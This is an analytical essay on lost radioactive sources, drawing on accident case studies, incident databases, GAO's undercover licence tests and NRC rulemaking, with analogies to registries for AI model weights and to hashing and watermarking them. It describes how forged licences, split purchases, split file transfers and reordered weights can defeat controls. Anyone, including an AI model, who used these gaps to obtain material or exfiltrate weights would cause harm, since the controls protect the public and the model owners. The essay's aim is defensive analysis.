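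When a search fails to find a lost source, the team has to decide when to stop. In India, a carrier lost a package containing an iridium source. Investigators gave up after several months because the source was weak and decaying quickly, and records suggested that the package was intact. It later turned up at the cargo office where the search had begun. In another Indian case, thieves had thrown an oil-well source into a river. The source had a half-life of about 450 years and the public could reach the spot, so the team kept searching until they recovered it.

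### Programmes that collect unwanted sources

Many holders know what sources they have but can't dispose of them, because no commercial site will accept them or because they can't pay. In the United States, the Off-Site Source Recovery Program collects disused sources of American origin that pose a security or health risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, funds the work. According to the NNSA, holders register a source online and pay nothing for its removal. The NNSA also supports a scheme run with state regulators for sources that commercial sites will take.

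Since 1997 the program has recovered more than 48,000 sources, with a combined activity of more than 1.5 million curies (55,500 TBq), from 1,770 sites in all 50 states and 29 foreign countries. FAS (2017) reported a total of nearly 40,000 sources and about 1.25 million curies at the end of 2017. Based on these rounded figures, the program collected about 2,000 sources a year in its first two decades and a little under 1,000 a year since.

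The program may have slowed because it turned to larger and more difficult machines, so the slower pace doesn't necessarily mean that the supply is running out. Two teams from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) removed 190,023 curies in their first 100 joint shipments, between 2019 and January 2025, which would be most of the activity recovered since 2017. In one recent year, the NNSA worked with 60 volunteer sites in 30 states, and each removal took months or years to plan. Removals abroad can be even more complicated. The NNSA needed the Guatemalan government, a defence agency and a specially certified container to remove one disused source from Guatemala in 2026. Other countries can ask the IAEA for help, and the IAEA regularly sends missions to advise on recovering disused sources and preparing them for storage, according to World Nuclear News' *Initiative launched for management of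 sealed sources*.

A buyer who expects the government to collect a source for free has less reason to save for its disposal. But free collection helps with sources whose owners never saved, and it gives holders no reason to hide what they have. FAS rightly puts "orphan" in quotation marks when describing the sources the program took, because most came from holders who knew about them and asked for help. In the IAEA's terms, these sources were disused, and the program collected them before they were forgotten.

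## Accident reports on lost and abandoned sources

Collection programmes depend on holders coming forward. When nobody has, lost radioactive sources have often been discovered only after scrap workers fell ill. The IAEA reviews serious accidents at the request of the countries concerned, and its reports usually record who was supposed to look after the source and how that arrangement ended.

### Goiânia, 1987

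The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil. In 1971 the national nuclear regulator, CNEN, approved the clinic's import of a radiotherapy machine containing caesium-137. The licence made a physicist and one of the doctors who owned the clinic jointly responsible for the source. They had to tell CNEN about any significant change to the machine or the building.

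The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) gives the fullest account of the accident. Around the end of 1985, a clinic with two radiotherapy machines left its building. The cobalt-60 machine went to new premises under a new partnership, but the caesium machine stayed behind, and the parties disputed who owned the contents of the old clinic. Nobody properly informed CNEN, Brazil's nuclear energy commission. Most of the building was then demolished, but the treatment rooms were left standing and derelict, and vagrants apparently used them.

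CNEN had known about this source for 14 years and knew whom it had made responsible for it, but it did not inspect hospitals. The health ministry was in charge of inspections and had passed them to the state governments in 1976, and some states carried them out more fully than others. An inspector who visited the clinic at any time in the next 21 months would have found the machine.

In September 1987 two men heard a rumour that the ruin held valuable equipment. They used simple tools to remove the steel and lead assembly that held the source, and by September 13 they had taken it by wheelbarrow to a house half a kilometre away. Both were vomiting that day and blamed something they had eaten. A doctor who saw one of them two days later diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food.

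The assembly contained 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that crumbles easily and dissolves in water. One of the men broke through the capsule's thin steel window with a screwdriver and scooped some out. He thought it might be gunpowder and tried to light it. On September 18 he sold the pieces to a junkyard owner, who saw the capsule glowing blue that night. The owner thought the powder might be valuable, or even supernatural, so he took it indoors and invited neighbours and relatives to see it. Over the next few days people took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. A six-year-old girl handled it while eating.

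Doctors diagnosed the junkyard owner's wife with a food allergy too, and suspected tropical diseases in other patients. She worked out the cause herself. On September 28 she and an employee fetched the remains from another junkyard that had since bought them, and took them in a bag by bus to the city's public health department. She told a doctor there that the contents were "killing her family". He left the bag on his desk for some time, then became worried and moved it to a chair in the courtyard.

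Meanwhile a doctor at the tropical diseases hospital had begun to suspect radiation. He and his colleagues contacted a physicist who was visiting the city. The next morning the physicist borrowed a detector from an office that prospected for uranium. Whichever way he pointed it, the needle went to the top of the scale while he was still some distance from the building, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. The second detector's readings convinced him that the radiation was real. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

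The junkyard owner's wife, the six-year-old girl and two employees who had worked on the lead shielding all died. The owner received a higher dose than his wife but survived, possibly because he spent more time out of the house. Up to 28 other people had radiation burns. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found 249 with contamination on or inside their bodies. They moved 200 people out of 41 houses and demolished seven homes.

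More than 700 workers took part in the response, according to the IAEA, including soldiers and staff from private companies. They collected about 3,500 cubic metres of waste. The caesium salt had occupied 31 cubic centimetres, so

3,500 m³ ÷ 0.000031 m³ ≈ 113 million,

or more than a hundred million cubic metres of waste for each cubic metre of source. The IAEA blames much of this on very strict clean-up limits, which officials chose under political and public pressure. IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy* puts the time for which the waste must stay isolated at 300 years. That is ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the activity will remain.

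The courts were still deciding who was to blame when the IAEA published its report. The agency insisted that the people named on the licence remained responsible for the source, whatever the regulator did or failed to do. That principle seems right, but it didn't help once the clinic's owners had fallen out over property. A dispute over who owns a failed AI company's servers could likewise leave its old models with several possible owners and nobody looking after them.

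The investigators also thought the outcome depended heavily on the material. They wrote that without the blue glow and the soluble salt, the accident might have gone much like an earlier one in Mexico, in which nobody died.

### Ciudad Juárez, 1983–84

That earlier accident involved the radiotherapy machine that a Juárez hospital bought second-hand in 1977 and never used. NRC's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident* adds that the buyer, a private clinic, had asked the Mexican authorities about a licence before the machine arrived, and that they explained the requirements. The NRC assumes that the clinic then stopped pursuing the licence and put the machine in its warehouse. If so, the source was outside effective control almost from the day it entered Mexico.

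The export papers listed the source's activity as 1,003 curies (37 TBq) of cobalt-60, which had decayed to about 400 curies (15 TBq) by late 1983. The source consisted of some 6,000 metal pellets, each a millimetre across. A clinic electrician and others dismantled the machine in about November 1983, and somebody deliberately broke the capsule open while loading or moving it. The electrician sold the parts to a scrapyard on December 6. Workers there moved scrap with a magnet, which spread the magnetic pellets around the yard. Within days, two foundries had melted some of the pellets into reinforcing bars and table bases.

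Nobody noticed the contamination for more than a month, until a truck carrying reinforcing bars took a wrong turn in New Mexico on January 16, 1984, and passed a radiation detector at the Los Alamos laboratory. If the driver had followed the proper route, the steel would have gone undetected for longer. Ten days later, investigators found an electrician's truck parked in a residential street in Juárez with radioactive pellets still in it. The radiation a metre away reached 50 roentgens an hour, enough to give a bystander a radiation worker's normal annual limit in about six minutes.

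Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 1999) gives dose estimates for 780 people. Seven received between 3 and 7 sieverts, a dose that can kill if received all at once, and 73 received between 0.25 and 3 sieverts. No one died, perhaps because many of the doses built up over weeks.

Recovering the steel took a lot of work. Between 500 and 931 tons of contaminated bars had entered the United States, and builders in Arizona had already used some in about 27 concrete projects. The foundry that made the table bases had sent 33,000 castings to 1,400 customers, and inspectors found that about 2,500 of the castings were contaminated. American states and territories spent roughly $233,000, not counting spending by federal agencies, private companies or anyone in Mexico. Mexico probably bore most of the burden. Time's *Aftermath of a Nuclear Spill* reported that 3,500 tons of the steel had stayed there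 and that officials had so far found 30 to 40 houses built with it.

After Mexican investigators found the machine, American records showed that it had passed from the manufacturer to a hospital in Lubbock, then to a dealer in Fort Worth, and then to the clinic. Everyone on the American side had followed the rules, but the records couldn't be used to track the machine within Mexico, where no regulator was following it. AI developers could have the same difficulty when they hand weights to a cloud partner, if their registry records the delivery but nobody tracks the copy afterward.

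### Samut Prakan, 2000

KSE, a company that sold radiotherapy equipment, lost a source in Samut Prakan, a province next to Bangkok. It knew the source was radioactive. The source came from a licensed Bangkok hospital, which stopped using its cobalt-60 machine in 1994. Siemens, the manufacturer, no longer made such machines. The Canadian maker of the replacement could not take back another company's source, and the hospital had nowhere to store it. *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (IAEA, 2002) reports that the hospital sold the old machine to KSE, which was the Canadian firm's local agent. Reportedly, neither told the regulator.

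The regulator had good reason to watch KSE. The company was licensed to store one machine, for a doctor who had imported it in 1974 and was still looking for a suitable place to install it. In 1993 KSE said it needed more space because it expected further disused machines. The regulator rejected its proposed site and advised it to license its sources or hand them over. In 1996 inspectors apparently found three machines for which KSE had no licence, and KSE still had all three in 1999. As a private company, it would have had to pay to hand them over. The regulator had eight inspectors for about 650 licences and admitted that it could not carry out its annual inspections effectively.

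In 1999 KSE lost the lease on its warehouse. It returned the doctor's machine and notified the regulator. It moved the other three to its parent company's car park without telling the regulator. Local residents dated the move to October. The fence had gaps, and people from the flats across the street played football near the machines.

Scrap collectors acquired part of one machine in late January 2000 and claimed to have bought it. The machine carried the international radiation symbol, which they didn't recognise, and a warning in a language they couldn't read. On February 1 a junkyard worker cut the part open with a torch, and the source fell out without anyone realising what it was. Its activity had fallen from 196 TBq when new in 1981 to 15.7 TBq, still more than 500 times the dangerous amount for cobalt-60.

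Doctors at a local hospital compared three patients with similar symptoms, suspected radiation and called the regulator on February 18. Two officers drove towards the junkyard with their detectors on and located the radiation that evening. Ten people had received high doses, and three junkyard workers died within two months. The capsule stayed intact, so there was no contamination to clean up.

The IAEA concluded that applying the lessons of a similar accident in Istanbul, in the winter of 1998–99, could have prevented this one. That is a little harsh, since the agency did not publish its Istanbul report until 2000. The regulator's own inspection was a better opportunity to prevent the accident. By 1996 the regulator had nearly all the information it needed, but the inspection did not lead to a deadline.

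### Lia and Mayapuri

The Soviet Union powered some remote equipment, such as navigation systems, with generators that turned the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. The generators had a working life of 10 to 20 years. Some were still around when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and they became legacy sources in countries that had not ordered them.

On December 2, 2001, three men from the Georgian village of Lia were collecting firewood in a forest when they found two hot metal objects. They spent the night there, using the objects as heaters. Within about three and a half hours of first contact, they had headaches and were vomiting. They reached a hospital only on December 22, after their families had gone to the police. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lia, Georgia* (2014) identifies the objects as strontium-90 sources with an activity of 1,295 TBq, about 25 times that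 of the Goiânia source, although strontium-90 is less dangerous for the same activity. One man died after more than two years in hospital, according to Amusing Planet's *The Radiological Incident in Lia, Georgia* (2020).

The IAEA attributes the accident mainly to unauthorised abandonment and to the lack of clear warnings on the sources. Nobody seems to have established exactly when control lapsed, but it may well have been ten years or more before the men found the sources. Amusing Planet reports that there were originally eight such sources and that searchers had found only six. If that is correct, enough information had survived to show that two were missing, but not to locate them.

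The University of Delhi lost track of a radioactive source even though the university hadn't dissolved, moved or changed hands. It had an irradiator, a machine for exposing samples to radiation, that nobody had used since 1985. In February 2010, during a campus-wide clearance of unwanted objects, it auctioned the irradiator to a scrap dealer in the Mayapuri district. According to Kinker and colleagues, no one involved realised that it contained cobalt-60.

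In March the dealer cut off a piece to find out what metal it was and gave it to another dealer, who kept it in his wallet. By mid-April eight people were in hospital with radiation injuries, and one of them later died. The authorities recovered eight pieces from the first shop, two from a shop nearby and one from the wallet. There appears to be no published Indian investigation as detailed as the IAEA's reports. Kinker and colleagues do not give the activity of the source or the cost of the clean-up.

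The irradiator had stood unused for 25 years and apparently harmed nobody. The accident began when people who didn't know what it was tried to clear it out. AI companies also clear out old equipment, and a technician who sends unlabelled drives to a recycler could make a very similar mistake.

### Cikande, 2025

The latest of these cases is still partly unsolved. On July 23, 2025, a detector at Dutch customs picked up low levels of radiation from a container of Indonesian sneakers on its way to Switzerland. ANVS (2026), the Dutch nuclear regulator, reports that the soles contained up to 1.3 becquerels of caesium-137 per gram, 13 times the Dutch limit. The danger was slight, since keeping the shoes under a bed for two years would give the owner about the same dose as one dental X-ray. ANVS still alerted other countries, because caesium is not used to make shoes.

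On August 19 the US Food and Drug Administration reported traces in frozen shrimp, also from Indonesia. The shrimp factory shut down and its workers lost their jobs (Mongabay, *Radioactive leak in Banten exposes workers to danger, reveals regulatory failures*, 2025).

BAPETEN, Indonesia's nuclear regulator, traced the contamination to an industrial estate at Cikande, about 70 kilometres west of Jakarta. The authorities suspected PT Peter Metal Technology, a company that melts stainless steel. They sealed its plant on September 15 and questioned the company and 15 local scrap dealers, according to Indonesia Sentinel (2025). The plant most likely melted a caesium source hidden in a load of scrap, as the Juárez foundries had done with cobalt, though investigators don't appear to have published proof.

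BAPETEN counted 22 affected factories and 13 other places, including scrapyards. *Indonesia begins cleanup of radioactive Cs-137 in Cikande*, by Sulistiyandari, reports that health officials screened 1,562 workers and gave those with potential exposure Prussian blue, a drug that removes caesium from the body. According to ANTARA, the national news agency, the only contaminated site left at one stage was a house in a nearby village, where officials were still trying to identify the source of the radiation. BAPETEN declared the clean-up of the estate complete in April 2026, after workers had removed about 1,136 tons of material.

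The origin of the caesium is less clear. The environment minister, Hanif Faisol Nurofiq, suspected that it had come from abroad, because only reactors produce caesium-137 and, he said, Indonesia has none (ANTARA, *Indonesia probes foreign source of Cesium-137 contamination*). This is weak evidence that the scrap itself was imported. Factories in many countries use imported caesium gauges, so a source made abroad could have spent decades in an Indonesian plant before anyone threw it out.

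Indonesia opened a criminal investigation in October 2025 (Jakarta Globe, *Indonesia Probes Possible Crime Behind Radioactive Contamination in Banten*, 2025). It was still under way that December, according to JAEA slides on Indonesian nuclear forensics (2025). The slides also list a 2020 caesium case in a South Tangerang housing complex, which ended in a conviction, and note that Indonesia's database of radioactive sources covers only material from 2010 onwards. A caesium gauge from 1995 would still have had half its activity in 2025 but might not be in the database. ANVS described the 2025 case in July 2026 without naming the original source or its last holder.

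### The causes compared

The table sets out how far each of five causes contributed to the six accidents.

| Case | Disused, with no proper transfer | Change of premises or owner | Lost or missing records | Lost staff memory | Sale as ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia | Yes | Yes, the clinic moved amid a dispute | Licence on file, but out of date | No sign of it | Yes, by the men who took it |
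| Ciudad Juárez | Yes, never put into service | Not after 1977 | Probably never licensed in Mexico | Yes | Yes, by an employee |
| Samut Prakan | Yes | Yes, one sale and one lost lease | National inventory incomplete | No | Yes, by scrap collectors |
| Lia | Yes | Yes, the state dissolved | Partly, it seems | Probably | No |
| Mayapuri | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, by the university |
| Cikande | Unknown | Unknown | Database starts in 2010 | Unknown | Probably, as scrap |

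Disuse is the only cause present in all five cases whose history is known. Forgetting is less common, though it seems to have been the main problem in Juárez and Delhi, where an accurate register and a label that staff understood might well have prevented the accident. In Goiânia and Samut Prakan the holders knew about their machines but had no cheap and easy way to get rid of them, and nobody made them act when they moved.

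An AI developer's registry would likewise guard mainly against forgetting about weights, and less against putting off a decision about them. The accident reports suggest that the riskiest moments are predictable, such as the end of a lease, a sale or a clear-out, so it would be sensible to require a check at those times.

No holder or regulator in the six cases discovered the loss by comparing a register with what was in storage. Doctors raised the alarm in Samut Prakan, and a dying woman raised it in Goiânia before doctors had worked out what was wrong. Radiation detectors caught the steel and the shoes, in one case only because a driver was lost. In Delhi and Georgia, the loss came to light only after people were injured. Stolen weights don't injure the people who handle them, so a developer that neglects reconciliation is much less likely to learn of a loss another way.

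Much of the damage also happened because the machines had scrap value. The people who took them apart mostly wanted steel and lead, and had no interest in radiation. Used drives and servers likewise have a resale price that doesn't depend on the models stored on them.

### Sources that harmed nobody

Accident reports can show how control of a source fails, but not how often such a failure leads to harm. Suppose one country has 50 abandoned sources and another has 5,000, and each country has five serious accidents. The risk per source is 10% in the first country and 0.1% in the second, yet the two sets of reports could look much the same.

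For the same reason, the table can't show which causes are most dangerous. Many disused machines sit in hospital basements for years without incident, and clinics often move without losing anything. To measure how much a move raises the risk, researchers would also need records of uneventful moves, which investigators have no reason to write up.

Even serious accidents are unevenly documented. The IAEA's Goiânia report lists earlier ones in Mexico City (1962), Algeria (1978) and Morocco (1983), and notes that useful information has been lost through patchy reporting. The agency depends on what governments tell it, and its later reports explicitly avoid questions of legal responsibility. They therefore explain what happened in the junkyard better than why a licence holder stopped keeping track of the source.

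Successful searches reveal some of what the accident reports leave out. In Moldova, a survey of current and former employees reportedly led searchers to more than 500 orphan sources. An AI company could likewise survey former engineers about abandoned model weights.

The search in Georgia is better documented. IAEA specialists consulted old telephone books to find industries that might have used sources, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, Georgia had recovered as many as 300 sources since the mid-1990s. Over the same period, lost sources had killed at least one person there and burned many others. So most of the 300 had probably not killed anyone before they were found, although the count excludes sources that are still missing.

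In the mountain region of Racha, one team found a powerful caesium source in a pile of dirt on the floor of a derelict factory. A smaller one was in a house in another village, in a tin of nuts and bolts above a workbench. Only a thin wooden wall separated it from the family's bedroom. Neither source had records, and the team could not tell where they had come from.

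## What incident databases and undercover tests show about source tracking

Each accident report describes one loss in detail. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database gives a broader count by collecting government reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that is, or has been, outside regulatory control, such as stolen uranium found with a smuggler or a gauge thrown out with scrap.

By the end of 2025 the database contained 4,626 incidents going back to 1993. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), 730 of them were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those happened during authorised transport, rising to nearly 70% in the past decade. In more than 59% of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material. The article puts the phrase "about 400 incidents" next to that last percentage, but 400 is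 roughly the number of all transport thefts:

730 × 0.55 ≈ 400 thefts in transport

400 × 0.59 ≈ 240 with the material still missing

Few of the 4,626 incidents appear to involve terrorists. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA considers 359 of them likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use and 3,147 unlikely to be, and it has too little information to classify the other 1,120. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that investigators have confirmed a link to trafficking in only about 4% of thefts. Stolen sources also tend to be weak. Of 20 thefts governments reported in 2024, 18 involved Category 4 or 5 sources, according to JAEA, and 10 of those sources were still missing. The authorities had recovered the stronger sources stolen in the other two thefts.

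One exception was a technician in Arizona who stole three iridium devices, used for inspecting welds, from his workplace in April 2019. He meant to release the material at a shopping mall, according to a court filing, but police arrested him after a two-hour standoff.

### Why the database gives no loss rate

Reporting is voluntary. The database has 145 participating states, but only 34 reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have lost nothing, or they may have failed to notice a loss or chosen not to report it. The yearly totals also depend on reporting habits. The count rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025 because some governments reported older incidents late, and a jump in 2006 and 2007 came from a change of practice in one country. A government that installs better detectors will find more lost sources, so its record can look worse even if its control is improving. Outsiders can't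 correct for any of this, because only participating states have full access to the entries.

Incident counts also depend on what each database includes. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that the NRC recorded 4,512 "nuclear materials events" in the United States from 2011 through 2020, or about 450 a year. The long-term average in the IAEA's worldwide database is about 180 a year. The two counts measure different things, because the American figure includes leaking sources and workers who received too much radiation.

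A loss rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of sources in use, which the database doesn't contain. The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year. Four hundred transport thefts over 33 years is about 12 a year, or 0.6 per million shipments, but this rate is close to meaningless because the theft count covers only thefts that governments chose to report, while the shipment estimate is worldwide and probably includes many shipments with too little material to be worth reporting. We also can't tell from the 2024 thefts whether weak sources are easier to steal or just more common.

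The share of thefts in transport is more informative, because most sources presumably spend most of their time in a building. Suppose that sources are in transit 2% of the time. The risk of theft per hour would then be

(0.55 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.45 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 60

times as high in transit as elsewhere. The 2% is a guess, but sources would have to be in transit more than half the time for the risks to be equal. The main reason for caution is that people notice some thefts more readily than others. A customer who is expecting a delivery will ask where it is, whereas a disused source could disappear from a storeroom without anyone missing it for years. So the database may well exaggerate the danger of transport compared with the danger of neglect.

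The US tracking system has a gap at the same point. It doesn't follow a shipment between the sender's report and the recipient's, so it can show that a source is overdue but not where it is.

### GAO's undercover purchases

The database includes only material that someone noticed was missing or out of place. If a criminal bought a source with a convincing licence, the seller would record an ordinary sale and have nothing to report. GAO, Congress's auditor, has tested three times whether such a purchase is possible.

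In the first test, which GAO reported in 2007, investigators set up a fictitious company and obtained a real licence from the NRC. They altered the licence and used it to get sellers to agree to supply devices that together contained a dangerous amount of radioactive material.

The second test was harder to pass because officials now visited unknown applicants before granting a licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, published in 2016, describes how investigators created three fictitious companies and rented an empty space for each, without trying to make it look like a working business. They applied for licences to hold a Category 3 source just below the Category 2 threshold. In two cases the visiting officials asked enough questions to turn the company down, but in the third the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence. GAO again altered the licence, and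 sellers committed to supply several Category 3 quantities that added up to Category 2.

In the third test, investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. From 2020 they set up five shell companies with websites in four states and made the forgeries from images found online, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. They sent a forged licence to two American vendors, paid the invoices and had the goods shipped. Each package contained a Category 3 quantity. GAO's photographs of the deliveries date from November 2021 and March 2022. An investigator inspected each package on arrival and refused it, so the material went back to the vendor.

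GAO also tried to buy from abroad, to test American customs checks. One foreign vendor was ready to sell but first contacted the state regulator that had supposedly issued the licence. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. No American rule required the vendor to check the licence, and GAO points out that doing so was against the vendor's financial interest.

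Three orders are far too few to give a failure rate, but they do show that checking with the issuer made a difference, since the forgery failed when a seller did so and succeeded when sellers relied on the document. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the rules let a seller of a Category 3 quantity accept a copy of the buyer's licence, or the buyer's written statement that it has one, instead of asking the regulator.

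Nobody has published an undercover test of the stricter controls on Category 1 and 2 quantities. GAO did not try to buy these quantities in 2022 because sellers must check the buyer's licence with the regulator or through the online License Verification System. The NRC says GAO excluded them because it agrees that the controls are effective, which may be true.

### How small purchases add up to a tracked quantity

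Suppose a buyer orders two identical Category 3 sources, each with an A/D ratio of 6, from different vendors. Together they have a ratio of 12, which is in Category 2. A single source of that strength would appear in the national tracking system, and its seller would have to check the buyer's licence. But each vendor has sold only a Category 3 source, so neither has to report the sale and neither knows about the other's.

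A licence limits how much material its holder may have, but if sellers see only a copy of the licence, a buyer can exceed the limit by showing the same copy to several of them. For Category 1 and 2 purchases, the verification service checks both the licence and the buyer's stock recorded in the tracking system, so it can catch a buyer who is about to exceed the limit. The NRC concedes in its published answers about the 2022 test that the tracking system would not have detected GAO's orders.

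Any threshold creates some version of this problem, and lowering the threshold to include Category 3 would move the problem down to Category 4. But the purchases would become much less practical, because a buyer who wanted a Category 2 quantity would need more than ten of the strongest Category 4 sources instead of two from Category 3.

### What the NRC changed after each test

After the 2007 test, the NRC tightened its screening of applicants and introduced site visits for unknown applicants. It launched the tracking system in 2009, a licence database in 2012 and the verification service in 2013. It also considered replacing some 20,000 paper licences with something harder to forge, but decided this would be impractical and too expensive. In 2009 its staff recommended including Category 3 sources in the tracking system, but the proposal failed because the commissioners split two to two.

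The 2016 results led to more training for the officials who visit applicants. In 2017 the staff reversed their earlier position and advised against tracking Category 3 sources or making sellers confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator. More than four years later, in December 2021, the commissioners accepted the advice on tracking but ordered the staff to draft a rule that would make sellers confirm licences. They also decided against security rules to stop holders from accumulating Category 3 sources into a Category 2 quantity, as the NRC's 2025 reply to GAO confirms. One of GAO's forged orders had arrived in November 2021, but NRC staff didn't hear about the operation until March 2022.

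GAO asked the NRC to require the checks immediately. The NRC had the power to order this but said it lacked a sufficient basis. Instead, it reminded sellers that they could call the regulator and asked trade associations to spread the message.

The draft rule followed in December 2022, and Dorman (2022), the agency's executive director for operations, explained it to the commissioners in *Proposed Rule*. Sellers would have to confirm the buyer's licence within the seven days before any Category 3 transfer, either through the verification service or with the authority that issued the licence. This would have stopped the forgeries of 2022. To prevent a repeat of the 2016 test, the rule would also require new applicants to show that they intended to use the material as stated, for example by installing safety equipment. The rule would not have added Category 3 sources to the tracking system.

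In March 2024 the commissioners announced they were "unable to reach a decision" on the draft, so it would not go forward. NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) formally ended the work that April.

### Health risk against economic damage

Commissioner Annie Caputo was among those who voted against the checks. In *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, she argued that the rule would affect more than 4,000 licence holders at a net cost of $23.1 million, and that the staff had not quantified any benefit. She regarded GAO's successes as isolated failures to apply sound rules, and pointed out that a search of the NRC's event database from January 2017 to February 2024 had found only one event involving a Category 3 source. A task force of 14 federal agencies and a state organisation had also found no significant security gaps that agencies weren't already addressing.

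Her argument reflects the NRC's general policy of matching security to the harm that radiation does to people's health. If a bomber scattered a Category 3 source over a city, the NRC would expect few or no prompt deaths from radiation.

GAO thinks this leaves out most of the damage. It estimates that a dirty bomb with a Category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths during evacuations and cost billions of dollars. Allison Bawden, who directed the work, said the economic and social consequences "differ very little" between large sources and Category 3 ones, according to The Washington Times (2024). The main example is a May 2019 accident at the University of Washington, which cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses. It involved about one curie (0.037 TBq) of caesium-137, a ratio of 0.37, which is well inside Category 4. Two other federal bodies, the NNSA and a Homeland Security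 office, do make economic damage central to their programmes.

The NRC's best reply is that GAO describes the consequences of an attack without estimating its likelihood. A rough calculation shows how much depends on that. If an attack would cost $2 billion, the $23.1 million rule would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by

23.1 million ÷ 2 billion ≈ 1.2 percentage points

over the period that the cost covers. Neither side has published an estimate to compare with that figure. The University of Washington case doesn't help, since a licence check wouldn't have prevented an accident at an established institution.

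Still, GAO's position on licence checks seems stronger. Even if licence holders paid the whole cost, it would average less than $5,800 each. Caputo's count of events is weak evidence because a successful purchase with a forged licence wouldn't normally produce an event report. The case for putting every Category 3 source in the tracking system is less clear, since that would be a continuing burden and would mostly record honest holders.

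By 2024 the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. As of March 2026, GAO had recorded no further action on the licence checks. The NRC had also postponed work on QR codes and similar features to make licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish testing them in early 2027. The stalled House bill on economic damage would also require the checks and the tracking. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its rules on radioactive materials, with the final version due on March 31, 2027, according to a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The revision covers the same parts of the regulations as the abandoned rule. But it comes from a presidential order to overhaul the agency's regulations, under which the NRC is trying to reduce burdens on licence holders, so the agency is unlikely to use it to add new ones.

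Rules for stronger sources are moving towards fewer checks. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to stop requiring holders of Category 2 quantities to verify every week that the material is still there. It reasons that workers use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss, and that holders must already be able to detect unauthorised removal. The first reason is fair for a device that workers take to building sites every morning, but it doesn't apply to a disused source.

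### What carries over to a registry of weights

GAO's tests involved strangers buying goods that are legally on sale, and no developer sells its retired models that way. The nearest equivalent is applying for access, as researchers did to get LLaMA from Meta, where an applicant could have invented a university post. GAO's results therefore can't show how often a registry of weights would fail, but they do identify places where a well-run registry could still have gaps.

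When a developer sends weights to a cloud partner, a matching entry from the recipient would at least confirm that they arrived, as it does for the strongest radioactive sources. The evidence for this comes mostly from the theft figures, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

If a thief splits a 2-terabyte model into 1,000 files of 2 gigabytes, an alarm that responds only to single transfers above 10 gigabytes won't go off. To detect this, the developer would have to add up transfers over time and across destinations, much as the NRC would have to add up sales from different vendors. A registry that lists only finished models has a similar weakness, because it omits late checkpoints that may be almost as capable.

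The forged licences are most directly relevant to paperwork, such as a partner's certificate that it has deleted its copy of a model, or an approval an employee presents to move weights to another system. Someone should confirm the approval with the person who supposedly gave it. The deletion certificate is harder to check, because the partner may sincerely believe it and still have a forgotten backup.

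## Experiments on identifying, finding and erasing copies of a model

An inspector checking whether a partner still has a copy of a model first has to recognise one. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whatever the file's size. Identical files always give identical codes. The chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a way to construct such a pair.

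A developer can record the hash of each checkpoint when saving it, then find copies later by hashing everything in storage and looking for matches. Hashing a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes. Each hash adds only 32 bytes to a registry entry. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, so an outside auditor could safely hold a list of hashes. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hashes among the typical evidence that a model in service is the authorised one.

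Matching hashes are close to proof that two models are identical, but a mismatch is very weak evidence that they are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury (2026) note in *Training Leaves Traces* that a hash stops matching after any change to the weights. For example, SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Changing one weight in a trillion likewise produces an unrelated hash, and fine-tuning or compression can change every weight.

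Hashes can also fail to match when the weights are identical. Engineers often convert a model to another file format or split it into a different number of files, which changes the hash of each file. A developer can avoid this by hashing each block of weights separately, in a fixed order. Copies encrypted with different keys also look unrelated until someone decrypts them. Hashes are therefore good at finding forgotten duplicates and backups, but a thief can quickly defeat them.

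### Marks placed in the weights

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the weights before handing over a copy. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, describe one of the clearer designs. A secret key selects a group of weights scattered through the model and assigns each a plus or minus sign. The software adds up the weights with those signs:

z = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₙwₙ, where each φ is +1 or −1.

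A positive total stands for the bit 1 and a negative total for 0. Suppose the owner wants a 1, with a safety margin of 0.5, but the total is −0.1. The software has to raise it by 0.6. If it may change 600 of the weights in the group, it moves each by 0.001, up or down according to its sign. Later training will change these weights slightly, but the changes mostly cancel out in the sum.

The standard mark is 32 bits long, with each bit repeated in several parts of the model. If the bits read from an unmarked model behave like coin tosses, all 32 would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries. A checker needs the suspect weights and the key, but not the original model. Zhang and colleagues report that marks stayed readable through three successive rounds of fine-tuning, though their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. They mainly considered further training, compression, pruning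 and the addition of other marks. A thief could also reorder the model's internal units without changing its behaviour. This would presumably hide the mark until the owner undid the reordering, because the key selects weights by position.

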